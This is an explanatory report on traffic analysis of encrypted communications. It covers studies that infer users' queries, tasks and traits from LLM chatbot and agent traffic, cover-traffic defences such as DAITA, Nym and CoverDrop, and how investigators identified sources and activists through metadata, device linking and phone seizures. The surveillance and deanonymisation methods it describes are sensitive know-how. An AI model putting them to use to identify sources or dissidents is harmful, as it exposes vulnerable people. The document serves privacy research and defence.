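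The largest study of 2026 doesn't help with this question either. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models running on their own server, which streamed the text without padding. The classifier had to assign each exchange to one of six kinds of task, such as summarising, writing code or solving a mathematical problem. It was right 67% of the time for prompts it had never seen (the abstract gives 77%), compared with 17% for guessing. It often confused code with mathematics because both produce similar step-by-step answers.

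That is well below the scores in *Whisper Leak*, but the tasks differed. The classifier had to recognise a kind of request across unrelated subjects, whereas McDonald and Bar Or looked for different wordings of one question. Pouryousef and colleagues also found that the size of the user's request, which padding the answers would not hide, was enough to identify the kind of task 52% of the time, mainly because people who want a summary have to send the text.

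None of these studies tested any of the leading models of late 2026. Whether those models leak more or less than the ones tested will depend largely on how their providers send the text.

### Agents leave a longer trail

An AI agent may search the web, run code and create an image before reporting back, and each step produces its own pattern of data volume and pauses. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer could tell from encrypted traffic which agent someone was using. Their classifier identified the correct agent out of 50 specialised ones 87% of the time, and distinguished five kinds of activity with 94% accuracy. Its performance fell only slightly when the traffic included agents absent from its training data.

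The agents people use can reveal something about them. A diagnostic agent, for example, suggests a doctor or a patient. The researchers divided occupations into 12 groups and tried to infer each user's group from the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 74% of simulated users in occupations that use AI heavily, and for 59% of simulated users across all occupations. If the groups were equally common, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For 49 real participants the figure was 69%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That test used the participants' preferences among agents, so it doesn't show how accurately real people's occupations could be inferred from their encrypted traffic.

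Agents that work in teams also produce recognisable traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents carry out ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs. From the traffic between the agents and their model, a classifier identified the task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Without data volumes, it was right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not conceal what a team is doing. But a classifier trained on teams organised one way was right only 52% of the time on teams organised another way, so an observer who didn't know how a target's agents worked together would do worse than the main figures suggest.

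Running the model on one's own computer keeps the conversation off the network, but an agent that looks up information online still has to visit websites, and an internet provider can see the addresses and times of those visits. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. An agent visits between 70 and 140 domains for one request, far more than a person usually would. From the addresses and times alone, the researchers recovered over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, using a measure they designed. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

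Some of the queries in that study came from invented personas. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) replaces human users with AI agents, which browse real websites as 15 different personas. A classifier could distinguish the personas from encrypted traffic, and even a model trained only to recognise websites contained information about which persona was browsing. Simulated users allow large experiments without recording anyone's private traffic. But each one follows a written character description, and real people are probably less consistent, so the results may overstate how easily an observer could tell real people apart.

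## Cover traffic: what it costs to hide the pattern

OpenSSH's fake keystrokes and the random text that some chatbot companies add to their answers each fix one leak. A more general defense is to make traffic look the same whatever people are doing. Designers have three techniques for this and usually combine them.

### Padding, constant rates and mixing

Padding every message to the same size hides its length. It doesn't hide how many messages someone sends, or when.

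Sending packets at a constant rate hides the traffic pattern. At regular intervals, the software sends a real packet if one is waiting and otherwise a dummy, which looks the same once encrypted. The intervals can also be random, as long as they don't depend on what the user is doing. Either way, an observer learns only that the software is running.

Someone who can watch several parts of a network might still match the packets entering a server with those leaving it. A mix is a server that prevents this by collecting packets from many people, removing a layer of encryption so that each packet looks different from when it arrived, and sending them on in a new order, either in batches or each after a random delay. Mixing hides who is communicating with whom, but not how much traffic flows on a user's connection.

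### What a constant rate costs

Suppose an app sends one 1,000-byte packet at fixed intervals, day and night. The table shows the data used per day, the average time a short text waits for the next packet, and the time a two-megabyte web page would take to transfer.

| One packet every | Data per day | Average wait for a text | Time for the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 24 kB | 30 minutes | 83 days |
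| Minute | 1.4 MB | 30 seconds | 33 hours |
| Second | 86 MB | Half a second | 33 minutes |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 35 GB | About a millisecond | 5 seconds |

Halving the wait always doubles the data. The hospital employee's forty-word message fits into one packet, and the reporter may not look at it for an hour, so a slow stream that uses little data is enough. A web page needs thousands of packets and several exchanges in succession, first for the text and then for the pictures. If mixing added a minute to each exchange, a page with ten of them would take ten minutes longer, and the browser or the website would probably have timed out by then.

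A browser could save data by sending at a constant rate only while a page loads, but then the length of the stream depends on the page. Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) simulated one such scheme, Tamaraw, in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. Tamaraw stops sending soon after the last real packet. A classifier could still identify 45% of visits to 95 websites using only the time when the traffic stopped.

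### The anonymity trilemma

In 2018, Debajyoti Das, Sebastian Meiser, Esfandiar Mohammadi and Aniket Kate proved that a network can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) summarises this result, which is called the anonymity trilemma.

The theorem assumes an observer who sees the traffic on every link but can't break the encryption. *On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (2019) points out that the observer doesn't need to interfere with the traffic. When a message arrives, the observer knows that one of two users sent it. Anonymity is strong if, for any two users, the observer's chance of identifying the sender is at most negligibly above 50%.

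A counting argument explains the simplest case. Let there be *N* users, one of whom sends a real message in each round. Each user also sends β dummies per round on average, and every message arrives within ℓ rounds. The true sender must have sent something in the last ℓ rounds. Everyone together sent ℓ(1 + βN) messages in that time, so the chance that the other suspect sent anything is at most

ℓ(1 + βN) / (N − 1).

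If the other suspect sent nothing, the observer knows who sent the message. Strong anonymity therefore requires that the other suspect almost certainly sent something too. In a large network that relies on dummies, this means ℓβ, the number of dummies each user sends in the time a message is allowed to take, must be at least about 1.

Suppose a million users each send one dummy message an hour and together send one real message per second. If messages must arrive within a minute, the formula gives 1.7%, so the observer can tell the two suspects apart in at least 98% of cases. Allowing an hour raises the figure to 100%, at which point strong anonymity is no longer ruled out, but it isn't guaranteed either.

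Strong anonymity is a demanding standard. In the one-minute version, nearly 17,000 messages went out during that minute, and an observer with no particular suspects would still have thousands of possible senders to consider. The theorem also covers only who sent a message, not which web page someone is loading. Pulls and colleagues nevertheless found a similar pattern for web pages, where the defences that worked added both extra data and delay.

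### DAITA: disguising VPN traffic

The Swedish company Mullvad offers its VPN customers a feature called DAITA, short for Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis. It is meant to stop a passive observer between the user and the VPN server, such as an internet provider, from recognising which websites the user visits or which videos they watch. It hides nothing from Mullvad itself.

DAITA pads all packets to the same size, and both the app and the server insert dummy packets. In the first version every connection followed the same rules for inserting them, so an observer could have subscribed to the service, recorded DAITA traffic and trained a classifier on it. According to Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms*, the server now picks a set of rules at random from thousands for each connection, and the new version needs about half as many dummy packets as the first.

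Pulls and colleagues, who designed the core technology, generate these rules with a program that writes small random sets of them, tests each set on simulated traffic, and keeps those whose overhead stays within a chosen limit. To test the approach, the researchers trained five classifiers on disguised traffic from 95 websites. The table shows the share of visits that the best classifier identified, first with ordinary training and then with training that continued until it stopped helping.

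| Defence | Ordinary training | Prolonged training | Extra data | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 97.1% | – | – |
| Random rules, dummies only | 75.2% | 93.5% | 59% | None |
| Random rules, dummies and delays | 26.0% | 78.3% | 98% | 68% |
| Constant rate (Tamaraw) | 32.5% | 44.8% | 129% | 73% |

Dummies alone gave almost no protection against a patient observer, and they made pages take 44% longer to load on a simulated connection of limited speed. Mullvad's description of version 2 mentions padding and dummies but no delays, so the second row is probably the closest to what customers get. However, it doesn't measure DAITA itself, because the tests were simulations with settings that differ from Mullvad's, in a closed world that favours the classifier. Mullvad says version 3 will add a new type of defence but doesn't say which.

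The results for video were better. When the researchers applied the rules with delays to streams of 100 films, the share a classifier recognised fell from 100% to 25%, while data use rose by 134%.

DAITA is optional, and thousands of people use it each day. They are probably a small minority of Mullvad's customers, since its app had more than a million downloads by May 2024, according to Karlstad University's *Cybersecurity researcher have developed new protection against AI analysis* (2024). Pulls and colleagues acknowledge that the changes to the VPN protocol likely make the traffic easier to censor.

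### Nym: a mix network for general use

Nym is a mix network that aims to protect its users from an observer who can watch the entire network. Each packet enters through a gateway, passes through three mix nodes and leaves through another gateway. Unlike Tor, Nym uses a new path for every packet.

All packets are 2,413 bytes long. Nym gives the default settings as an average delay of 15 milliseconds at each mix, a packet from the user about every 20 milliseconds, and an extra dummy about every 200. That makes 55 packets per second, or

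55 × 2,413 × 8 ≈ 1.06 million bits per second,

which matches the company's own figure of about 1 Mbps. A computer that stayed connected all day would send about 11.5 gigabytes, even if nobody touched it. Users can now adjust the stream between 0.7 and 2 Mbps and raise the delay to as much as 200 milliseconds per mix. They can also choose a fast mode that skips the mixes.

*Website fingerprinting on Nym* found that every page load produced a visible burst of traffic, although the company writes that an idle user and a busy one look the same to anyone watching. The user's software sent packets at a steady average rate, but the gateway at the other end caused the bursts by passing on a website's replies as soon as they came in. The table compares Nym's default settings with Tor. Time and data are relative to loading the same page directly, and the last column is the F1 score of a classifier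 used to recognise the website.

| Network | Time | Data | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 3.8 times | 1.6 times | 0.94 |
| Nym, small test network | 4.7 times | 4.7 times | 0.87 |
| Nym, live network | 12.9 times | 10 times | 0.69 |

The live network did better than the test network, but the researchers think this was because its nodes are far apart and many packets were lost and had to be resent. Without dummies, raising the average delay at each mix from zero to 100 milliseconds made pages easier to recognise, increasing the score from 0.91 to 0.98.

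The researchers propose two repairs. One adds dummy packets that imitate the bursts of web traffic and cuts the score to 0.39. The other sends the replies at a steady rate too and cuts it to 0.06, but uses more bandwidth. Three of the five researchers work for Nym, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They tested old versions of the software, and the current one may do better, though Nym's description mentions a steady stream only from the user's side. The weakness also matters less for messages, which mix networks were originally designed to carry.

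The number of people who use Nym is unclear. Cao and Green (2026), in *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym*, counted more than 550 nodes in 64 countries and cite traffic of about three billion packets a day. If clients sent all of these packets at the default rate, that would equal about 630 clients connected around the clock, or 5,000 connected for three hours a day. The Android app, one of five versions, had an estimated 13,000 downloads.

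Cao and Green, who are independent of the company, studied whether an attacker could take over part of the Nym network. Anyone can run a node, and the network is more likely to use nodes with a large deposit in its cryptocurrency and a good record of delivering packets. Cao and Green estimate that buying control of a fifth of the active nodes would cost up to $1.7 million. That might allow an attacker to follow some packets all the way through the network. An attacker could cut the cost by more than 99% with a few cheap nodes that drop test packets to make honest nodes look unreliable. Nym acknowledged the problem and began work on a new way to measure reliability.

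In a September letter, US senator Ron Wyden asked the NSA how well random delays, padding and cover traffic protect people against foreign states, and whether Tor or Nym is safer than an ordinary VPN. He asked for answers by 14 October (Wyden, 2026). A memo from Congress's research service, attached to the letter, cites Nym's own blog for the claim that mix networks defeat attempts to match traffic by its timing.

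### CoverDrop: a million readers as cover

DAITA and Nym have to disguise whatever their users do online. The Guardian's Secure Messaging only has to carry short texts from a source to a journalist, so hiding its traffic pattern takes far fewer resources. It uses CoverDrop, which the newspaper developed with the University of Cambridge and first deployed in April 2025. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

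Suppose the hospital employee has the Guardian's news app. Whenever any reader closes the app, it waits a random time, typically about ten minutes, then sends two encrypted messages of equal size to the newspaper. For nearly all readers, both are dummies. If the employee has written to a reporter, the real message replaces the next dummy. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, normally enough for more than 800 characters. The fixed size also prevents the leak that compression can cause.

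The messages go to a mix on the newspaper's premises. It discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages, adds new dummies until the batch has its usual size, and publishes the batch. Each reporter's software downloads every batch and tries to decrypt everything in it, but succeeds only with messages meant for that reporter. Replies travel the same way in the other direction, and every reader's app downloads them.

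The designers assume an observer who can monitor all of the employee's internet traffic, has full access to the newspaper's cloud servers, and may seize the phone. Each copy of the app contains an encrypted file of the same size whether or not the reader has ever contacted a journalist, so finding the file doesn't reveal whether they have. This protection fails if someone secretly copies the phone's storage twice and compares the copies. Spyware that records the screen would defeat the whole system. Sources also have to trust the newspaper, because its mix could identify them.

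By the designers' illustrative figures, someone who opens the app twice a day sends about three kilobytes and downloads up to 500, roughly as much as one illustrated news story. A computer on Nym's default settings sends that much in about four seconds. The drawback is that messages take up to an hour to arrive, according to *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* (Tobitt, 2026). Journalists therefore use the system for first contact and often continue on Signal or by phone, where the pattern of the conversation is visible again.

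The Guardian's app has a million daily users, according to Tobitt. If each opened it twice a day, the mix would receive about 167,000 messages an hour, nearly all of them dummies.

The security company 7A Security audited the system in 2023, before its release. The white paper reports no experiment in which a classifier tried to pick out sources from the app's real traffic. A classifier should learn little from traffic with fixed sizes and a schedule that doesn't depend on what the reader writes, but other parts of an app can give a source away. For example, the Android app normally reports crashes and slow performance to outside companies, and such a report could name the screen the reader had open. The developers set the app to stop this reporting when someone opens Secure Messaging, but only a test on live traffic could show whether an observer would notice the absence of these reports.

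### When using the tool is itself a clue

One objection to all such systems is that few people will accept slower connections and higher data use to hide a pattern they have never thought about, so those who do will stand out. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 employees learns that someone leaked a document through Nym. If ten employees use Nym, investigators have ten suspects, however well the network hides what each of them sent. SecureDrop, an older system that many newspapers use to receive documents, has the same problem because sources have to install Tor Browser, which Tobitt notes could draw suspicion to someone already under surveillance.

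The user numbers support the objection. Barman observed in 2021 that networks designed to resist traffic analysis had not caught on, and the thousands of DAITA users and the downloads of Nym's app don't suggest that much has changed. Low use also burdens the remaining users and puts off newcomers. According to Nym's white paper, a busier network can manage with shorter delays and less cover traffic, so a quiet one needs longer delays or more cover traffic to protect its users equally well.

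Barman attributes the lack of adoption partly to technical shortcomings and designed two research systems to address them. PriFi, built for an organisation's local network, makes all participants' traffic follow identical patterns. It adds little delay but uses a lot of bandwidth. Rubato, a messaging network for millions of people, lets them connect on their own schedules. Earlier networks of that size required everyone to stay online and constantly send dummy messages, which is hardly possible on a phone.

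CoverDrop avoids the objection because its dummy traffic is on by default in an app that people install to read the news. In the hospital example, everyone with the Guardian's app would be a possible source. This works only because the dummy traffic uses so little data. If a million readers each sent as much as a Nym client, the total would be about 11.5 million gigabytes a day, and no publisher could quietly add that to its app. Default cover traffic therefore suits short texts that can wait an hour, but not web browsing.

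Even for text messages, phones limit when an app can send cover traffic. The app was originally meant to send a message every hour, but Apple's and Google's systems restrict what apps can do in the background, so it now sends when the reader closes it. A messenger that sent dummy messages by default would face the same restrictions, and its users would not accept an hour's delay.

The Guardian's crowd of app users also hides some sources better than others. The newspaper gets many tips from the United States and Australia, but its app is most popular in Britain and the rest of Europe. Luke Hoyland, who leads the developers working with its reporters, told Tobitt that quite a lot of people are probably downloading the app to get in touch. An observer can't tell which message is real, but may well notice that someone who never read the Guardian installed its app a week before a story appeared.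 Sources are much better hidden if they have had the app for years, or if they live where many other people have it.

The code is public, so other newspapers could offer their readers the same protection. By March 2026 none was known to have done so, though several had copied the code and some were in talks with the Guardian.

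## Journalists, sources and dissidents: how people have been identified in practice

CoverDrop hides whether a user of the Guardian's app is writing to a reporter. Many sources use ordinary messengers instead. In the best-known prosecution of such a source, the FBI did not need a traffic classifier because it could get a record of who was messaging whom.

### The Treasury official and the reporter

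Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. From October 2017, Edwards passed such reports to Jason Leopold, a reporter at BuzzFeed News, which used them in about a dozen articles. Edwards photographed some documents and sent the pictures over an encrypted app, according to *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* identifies the app as WhatsApp, based on interviews and court records.

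In the summer of 2018, the FBI obtained a court order for a pen register, which records whom a phone communicates with and when, but not what people write. A US court must grant one if a prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation, so it is much easier to get than a search warrant.

According to an FBI agent's account in the complaint, quoted by ProPublica, Edwards's phone and the reporter's exchanged about 70 messages in some 20 minutes just after midnight on 1 August, within about six hours of the order taking effect. So rapid an exchange is hard to explain as anything but a conversation. BuzzFeed had published one of the articles the day before.

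The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Treasury employee charged with leaking details of Manafort's suspicious bank transactions* says it is unclear how investigators learned of these contacts, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributes the information to the pen register. A phone company would have seen only packets going to WhatsApp's servers, so the record almost certainly came from WhatsApp.

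The FBI also used search warrants to get Edwards's e-mails and phone records, both of which showed contact with the reporter. When agents arrested Edwards that October, they seized a flash drive that appeared to be the one holding the reports and a phone on which they could read some of the encrypted messages. Edwards pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2020 and received a six-month prison sentence in June 2021.

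The public record doesn't quite support ProPublica's description of the WhatsApp metadata as "pivotal", or the argument in Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain* that Edwards's mistaken trust in WhatsApp led to prison. The FBI already suspected Edwards when it asked for the pen register, and the e-mails and phone records also pointed to her. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it would have failed without the WhatsApp metadata.

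The investigation may also have exposed a second source. According to the Tracker, the FBI examined the phone records of Edwards's supervisor and found calls, texts and encrypted messages with the same reporter. Prosecutors had not charged the supervisor when the Tracker wrote its account.

### What WhatsApp and Signal hand over

An internal FBI guide from January 2021 lists what investigators can get from nine messaging apps. The transparency group Property of the People obtained it under freedom-of-information law. The table draws on accounts of the guide in Just Security and in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data*.

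| Service | Available to US investigators in 2021 |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Basic account details; with a warrant, the target's address book and a list of users who have the target in theirs; with a pen register, whom the target exchanges messages with, updated every 15 minutes |
| iMessage | Basic account details and 25 days of look-ups involving the target; the messages themselves if the user backs them up to iCloud without end-to-end encryption |
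| Signal | The dates of registration and last connection |

The address-book lists can include people who have never exchanged a message with the target. A reporter might be listed only because a source once saved their number.

WhatsApp confirmed to Rolling Stone that it responds to pen registers almost in real time, but said they cover only future messages and never the content. A phone company, by contrast, can look up last year's calls. If Edwards had stopped messaging the reporter before the order took effect, WhatsApp might have had nothing to hand over.

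ProPublica found more than a dozen cases since 2017 in which the US Justice Department had sought such orders for WhatsApp, and courts keep many others secret. A person familiar with the matter said that Britain, Brazil and India can get the same data. Company officials confirmed that they sometimes turn on this tracking without a legal order, including to investigate leaks inside Facebook. These accounts are from 2021, so the practice may have changed.

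Investigators can obtain some content without breaking the encryption. When a user reports a chat for abuse, the app sends WhatsApp five messages in readable form. WhatsApp users can also back up their chats to Apple's or Google's cloud, where investigators may be able to obtain them with a search warrant. By the time Just Security wrote about the guide, WhatsApp had begun to offer end-to-end encryption for these backups.

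Signal has much less data to hand over. Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena from Washington, D.C., that asked when the holders of 37 phone numbers had created their accounts and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had no information from the period in question for 24 others, and it gave investigators dates for the remaining six. The answer still implies that 30 of the 37 people used Signal, which might help an investigator decide whose phone to seize.

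Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight such demands published since 2016, the latest in November 2026. The company may have received others that it isn't allowed to reveal.

According to Just Security, the FBI could get little from Telegram either, although the company can read ordinary chats. Its users were relying on the company to refuse requests for their data.

### Push-notification records

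Apple and Google deliver notifications for many apps, so they may have records even when the messaging company does not. Each app on each phone has a token, a code that works as a delivery address. An investigator who gets an anonymous account's token from a messaging company can ask Apple or Google which customer the token belongs to. They may also know which app received a notification and when.

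In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden told the US Justice Department that foreign governments were demanding push notification records. Apple said the US government had prohibited it from disclosing such requests, and soon began requiring a judge's approval before handing over the data. The Washington Post reported in February 2024 that the FBI had used a push notification token in a child abuse investigation to identify a suspect on the encrypted messenger TeleGuard. No public case seems to involve a journalist's source.

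Signal's notifications only prompt the app to collect new messages, so they contain no message text. They could still show that a phone has Signal and roughly when messages reach it.

### WhatsApp's internal warning

A state that monitors its own networks doesn't have to ask a company for data about its users. WhatsApp's security team warned colleagues about this in an internal assessment in March 2024, writing that governments were "bypassing our encryption" to find out who talks to whom, who belongs to private groups, and perhaps where people are. The Intercept's *This Undisclosed WhatsApp Vulnerability Lets Governments See Who You Message* (2024) made the assessment public.

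The engineers described two methods. One matches the bursts of data that a group message sends to every member, and the other uses message delays to estimate how far away someone is. The government can then ask internet providers which customers were using the network addresses involved. This works only if the government has access to the connections of everyone in the conversation, usually because they are all in the same country.

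Bahramali and colleagues had already shown that matching bursts works on Telegram, so the technical claim is credible. The evidence that states do this to WhatsApp users is much weaker. The engineers called the exploitation "ongoing", but they described no specific instance and relied on reports by The New York Times and Amnesty International. They also wrote that inspection of network traffic is "completely invisible to us", so they could not have detected a state doing it.

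Meta's spokesperson, Christina LoNigro, said the company had "no evidence of vulnerabilities in how WhatsApp works". She called the document theoretical and said the issue was not unique to WhatsApp, a point the engineers had already made. Nobody has documented a case, but the method has been tested. LoNigro did not answer when asked whether Meta had investigated possible use of the method by Israel.

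Four employees told The Intercept that colleagues were worried about Gaza, whose internet access runs through Israeli cables. The magazine +972 and the news site Local Call had reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender rated residents on how likely they were to be militants. In a book, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, could raise such a rating. The military said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

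No public evidence shows that traffic analysis supplied any of this information, which could also have come from informants or seized phones. If traffic analysis did supply it, errors could be deadly. At the false-positive rate that Bahramali and colleagues measured after an hour of observation, a search of all 2.3 million people in Gaza for the members of one group would wrongly flag about 115 people.

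WhatsApp's security team considered adding random delays and dummy traffic. Delays would make the app feel slower for two billion people, and dummy traffic would drain batteries and use up mobile data. An optional mode for people at risk would spare other users these problems, but Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that those who turned it on could "stand out like a sore thumb". When asked what WhatsApp had done about traffic analysis, Meta named no specific protection.

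### Reading the messages on the phone

The Signal messages in recent US prosecutions seem to have come from phones or from people in the chats. In June 2026, prosecutors announced charges against 15 people in Minneapolis for conspiring to impede or injure immigration officers. The indictment cites over 100 messages and more than a dozen Signal group chats, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal chats cited in Minneapolis protest indictment*.

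The indictment doesn't explain how investigators got the messages. The Intercept's *How Did the Feds Get Into Anti-ICE Activists’ Signal Messages?* (2026) reports clues that they had physical access to some of the defendants' phones. Undercover agents can also read messages by joining a group, since end-to-end encryption doesn't hide messages from members. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that agents had joined activists' Signal chats and followed their discussions of politics and coming demonstrations.

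The FBI also extracted data from at least 13 devices after a June 2025 protest in Washington state, according to public records described in *Public Records Show FBI Secretly Extracted Data From ICE Protesters’ Phones* (Mitchell, 2026).

Deleting messages doesn't always remove them from a phone. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reports FBI testimony from a trial over an attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) explains that when an iPhone shows a preview of a Signal message, it saves the text in its own notification database. The FBI recovered incoming messages from that database even though Signal was no longer on the phone. This only works for someone who has the phone, and Signal lets users keep message text out of notifications.

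*Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* (Schneier, 2026) describes how German customs investigators have received suspects' messages as they arrive by linking a police computer to the suspect's account, much as a user would link a laptop. They get access by handling the phone, tricking the suspect into revealing a verification code, or intercepting the code when it arrives by SMS. Schneier writes that the method requires the user's consent, but someone who borrows an unlocked phone or intercepts an SMS doesn't need it. He also calls for a list of connected devices, but readers replied that both apps already have one, so a suspect who checks it could notice the extra computer.

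AI assistants that read the screen could become another way to identify people. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, warns that one person who asks an assistant to summarise a group chat exposes everybody in it. In November, Signal announced that its next version would block screen captures on iPhones and Android phones when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. The protection is on by default, but assistants may still read the screen through accessibility features, and Signal can't offer the same protection on Macs. Reuter doesn't report that anyone has been identified this way, so for now this is a risk rather than a method investigators are known to use.

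Commercial spyware can read messages on a phone remotely. EPIC's *Encrypted Messaging Platforms Still Under Attack* cites WhatsApp's 2019 lawsuit against NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, for hacking WhatsApp's servers to reach customers' phones.

### No public case of machine learning

No public court record or first-hand report seems to show that machine-learning traffic analysis has identified a journalist's source or a dissident. The closest cases involved simple timing analysis. They include the German Ricochet investigation, which concerned child abuse, and the FBI's 2012 case against Jeremy Hammond, an activist who took e-mails from the intelligence company Stratfor that WikiLeaks later published. As with Edwards, agents already had a suspect. According to the criminal complaint, they recorded when a computer on Hammond's home Wi-Fi connected to Tor and compared those times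 with when an informant saw his alias online.

The lack of a public case would be strong evidence only if such cases usually became public. Suppose agencies have used the method successfully 20 times, and each use had a 5% chance of becoming known. The chance that none of them did is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

so silence would be unsurprising. If each had an even chance of becoming known, the chance of complete silence would be about one in a million.

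If traffic analysis were used to identify someone, the public would probably not find out. Recording traffic leaves no trace on the target's phone. Courts can forbid companies to disclose demands for data, as one did for a year with the subpoena Signal received about 37 phone numbers. An agency that gets a lead from traffic analysis can then seize a phone and show the court only the messages, and intelligence services seldom have to explain their actions in court at all. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (Brough, Jensen and Albrecht, 2025) notes that British law allows bulk interception of metadata from encrypted messengers, and that some covert techniques may never become known.

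The lack of publicly known cases is still some evidence that police rarely use traffic classifiers for ordinary prosecutions in countries with open courts. Defence lawyers there have a reason to ask where evidence came from, and in known cases it mostly came from simpler methods, such as a court order, an undercover agent or a seized phone. Police who can use those methods have little need for a classifier.

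### What British climate activists do

Brough and colleagues studied what activists know and fear. In 2023, one of the researchers attended three protests, four meetings and a training session, and interviewed 15 activists, 13 of whom had taken part in civil disobedience.

The activists worried mainly about the police, especially infiltration and phone seizures. Undercover officers had spied on more than 1,000 British political groups between 1968 and 2008, and the recent American cases suggest that activists are still right to worry about both.

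Their defences were mostly social. For risky actions, they formed small groups in person, because they thought it was easier to spot a dishonest newcomer face to face. If the police took someone's phone, the others could remove that person from their chats. Activist trainers advised people to use a different code name in each app, and one group spread its activities over several apps so that no single app contained everything. Spreading activities this way seems less useful if the police seize a phone with all the apps on it.

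People often did not do what they had agreed. Organisers wanted protesters to leave their phones at home, but protesters frequently brought them because they needed news of locations and arrests. One group decided to move from WhatsApp to Signal, and later to Slack, a workplace chat service without end-to-end encryption, but its members ended up spread across all three. One member told the researchers, "I don't really know why Signal is more secure than WhatsApp".

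Many activists wrongly believed Telegram's chats were end-to-end encrypted by default. At one meeting, a respected organiser who was not a technical expert recommended Telegram for secure communication, and people downloaded it on the spot. Some groups chose the messenger Session because it needs no phone number and collects no user data.

Some British activists avoided secure apps because they feared looking suspicious to the police. One who had recently been arrested said that not having Signal helped show they had little to do with certain groups. Other activists thought that people who cared a lot about security might be undercover officers. The fear of looking suspicious also exists in the United States, where Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Crackdown on Dissent Is Targeting Signal and Zines* describes an "attempted criminalization of anti-surveillance measures".

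The participants were loosely connected, partly because the researchers found some of them through others. Brough and colleagues caution against applying the results to other activists. Britain also limits what its police may do to protesters. Activists in a country that monitors all internet traffic would have more reason to worry about their traffic patterns.

### Which protection helps against whom

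No single protection works against every observer. The table assumes that the app and the phone work as intended.

| Protection | Legal demand to the messaging company | Internet provider or Wi-Fi operator | Stranger or infiltrator in a chat | Someone with the unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger that stores little | Leaves little to hand over | Doesn't hide the app or bursts of traffic | No help | No help |
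| Hidden phone number | No help | No help | Hides the number | Hides the numbers of people not in the address book |
| VPN | Hides the network address, not the account | Hides the app, not the bursts | No help | No help |
| Tor | Hides the network address, not the account | Hides the app, not the bursts or the use of Tor | No help | No help |
| Newsroom system such as CoverDrop | Avoids the messaging company | Hides whether a message is real | Avoids group chats | Hides past contact if the phone doesn't reveal the password |

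A VPN or Tor would not have helped Edwards against the pen register, because WhatsApp would still have recorded which accounts were exchanging messages. If Edwards had used Signal instead, the same order would probably have produced nothing about the reporter, but the FBI would still have had the e-mails, the phone records and, after the arrest, the phone.

Hiding phone numbers helps most in large groups. An undercover agent who can see members' numbers can ask the phone company for their names. With only a Signal username, the agent would have to go to Signal, which can link a current username to an account if a court orders it to. Hiding numbers also protects people from strangers who collect numbers in bulk. The researchers who collected 3.5 billion WhatsApp numbers could match more than 57% of them to a profile photo, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Researchers find flaw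 exposing billions of phone numbers on WhatsApp*.

A system such as CoverDrop covers the most columns of the table for a source contacting a newspaper for the first time. SecureDrop also keeps messaging companies out of the exchange, but the source's use of Tor is visible.

None of these tools hides what happens before the source sends anything. Edwards had saved the reports, along with thousands of other files, to a flash drive that FinCEN supplied. If the hospital logs who opens each document and only three employees opened the one that leaked, it has three suspects before anyone looks at network traffic.

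## AI laboratories: what their encrypted traffic could expose

AI laboratories have secrets that outsiders want, and like the hospital, they can monitor their own staff's activity. The most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Laboratories also want to protect research plans, unreleased results, reports of security flaws, and their staff's contacts with outsiders.

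Metadata exposes an AI laboratory's contacts much more than its models or documents. An observer who records the encrypted transfer of a model between two data centres learns roughly how large the model is, but can't run it because the recording contains only ciphertext. An observer who records the transfer of a document likewise learns its approximate size but can't read it. With contacts, the secret is who communicates with whom, which is itself metadata.

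| Secret | What metadata might reveal | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | That a large transfer took place, when, and its rough size | Encryption barely changes length |
| Research plans and results | Busy periods; perhaps the topic of a researcher's chatbot session | *Whisper Leak*, which tested artificial queries |
| Security reports | That the laboratory is in touch with a particular supplier or evaluator | Studies of phone records |
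| Staff contacts | Who is in touch with whom, when and how often | Studies of phone records; the Edwards case |

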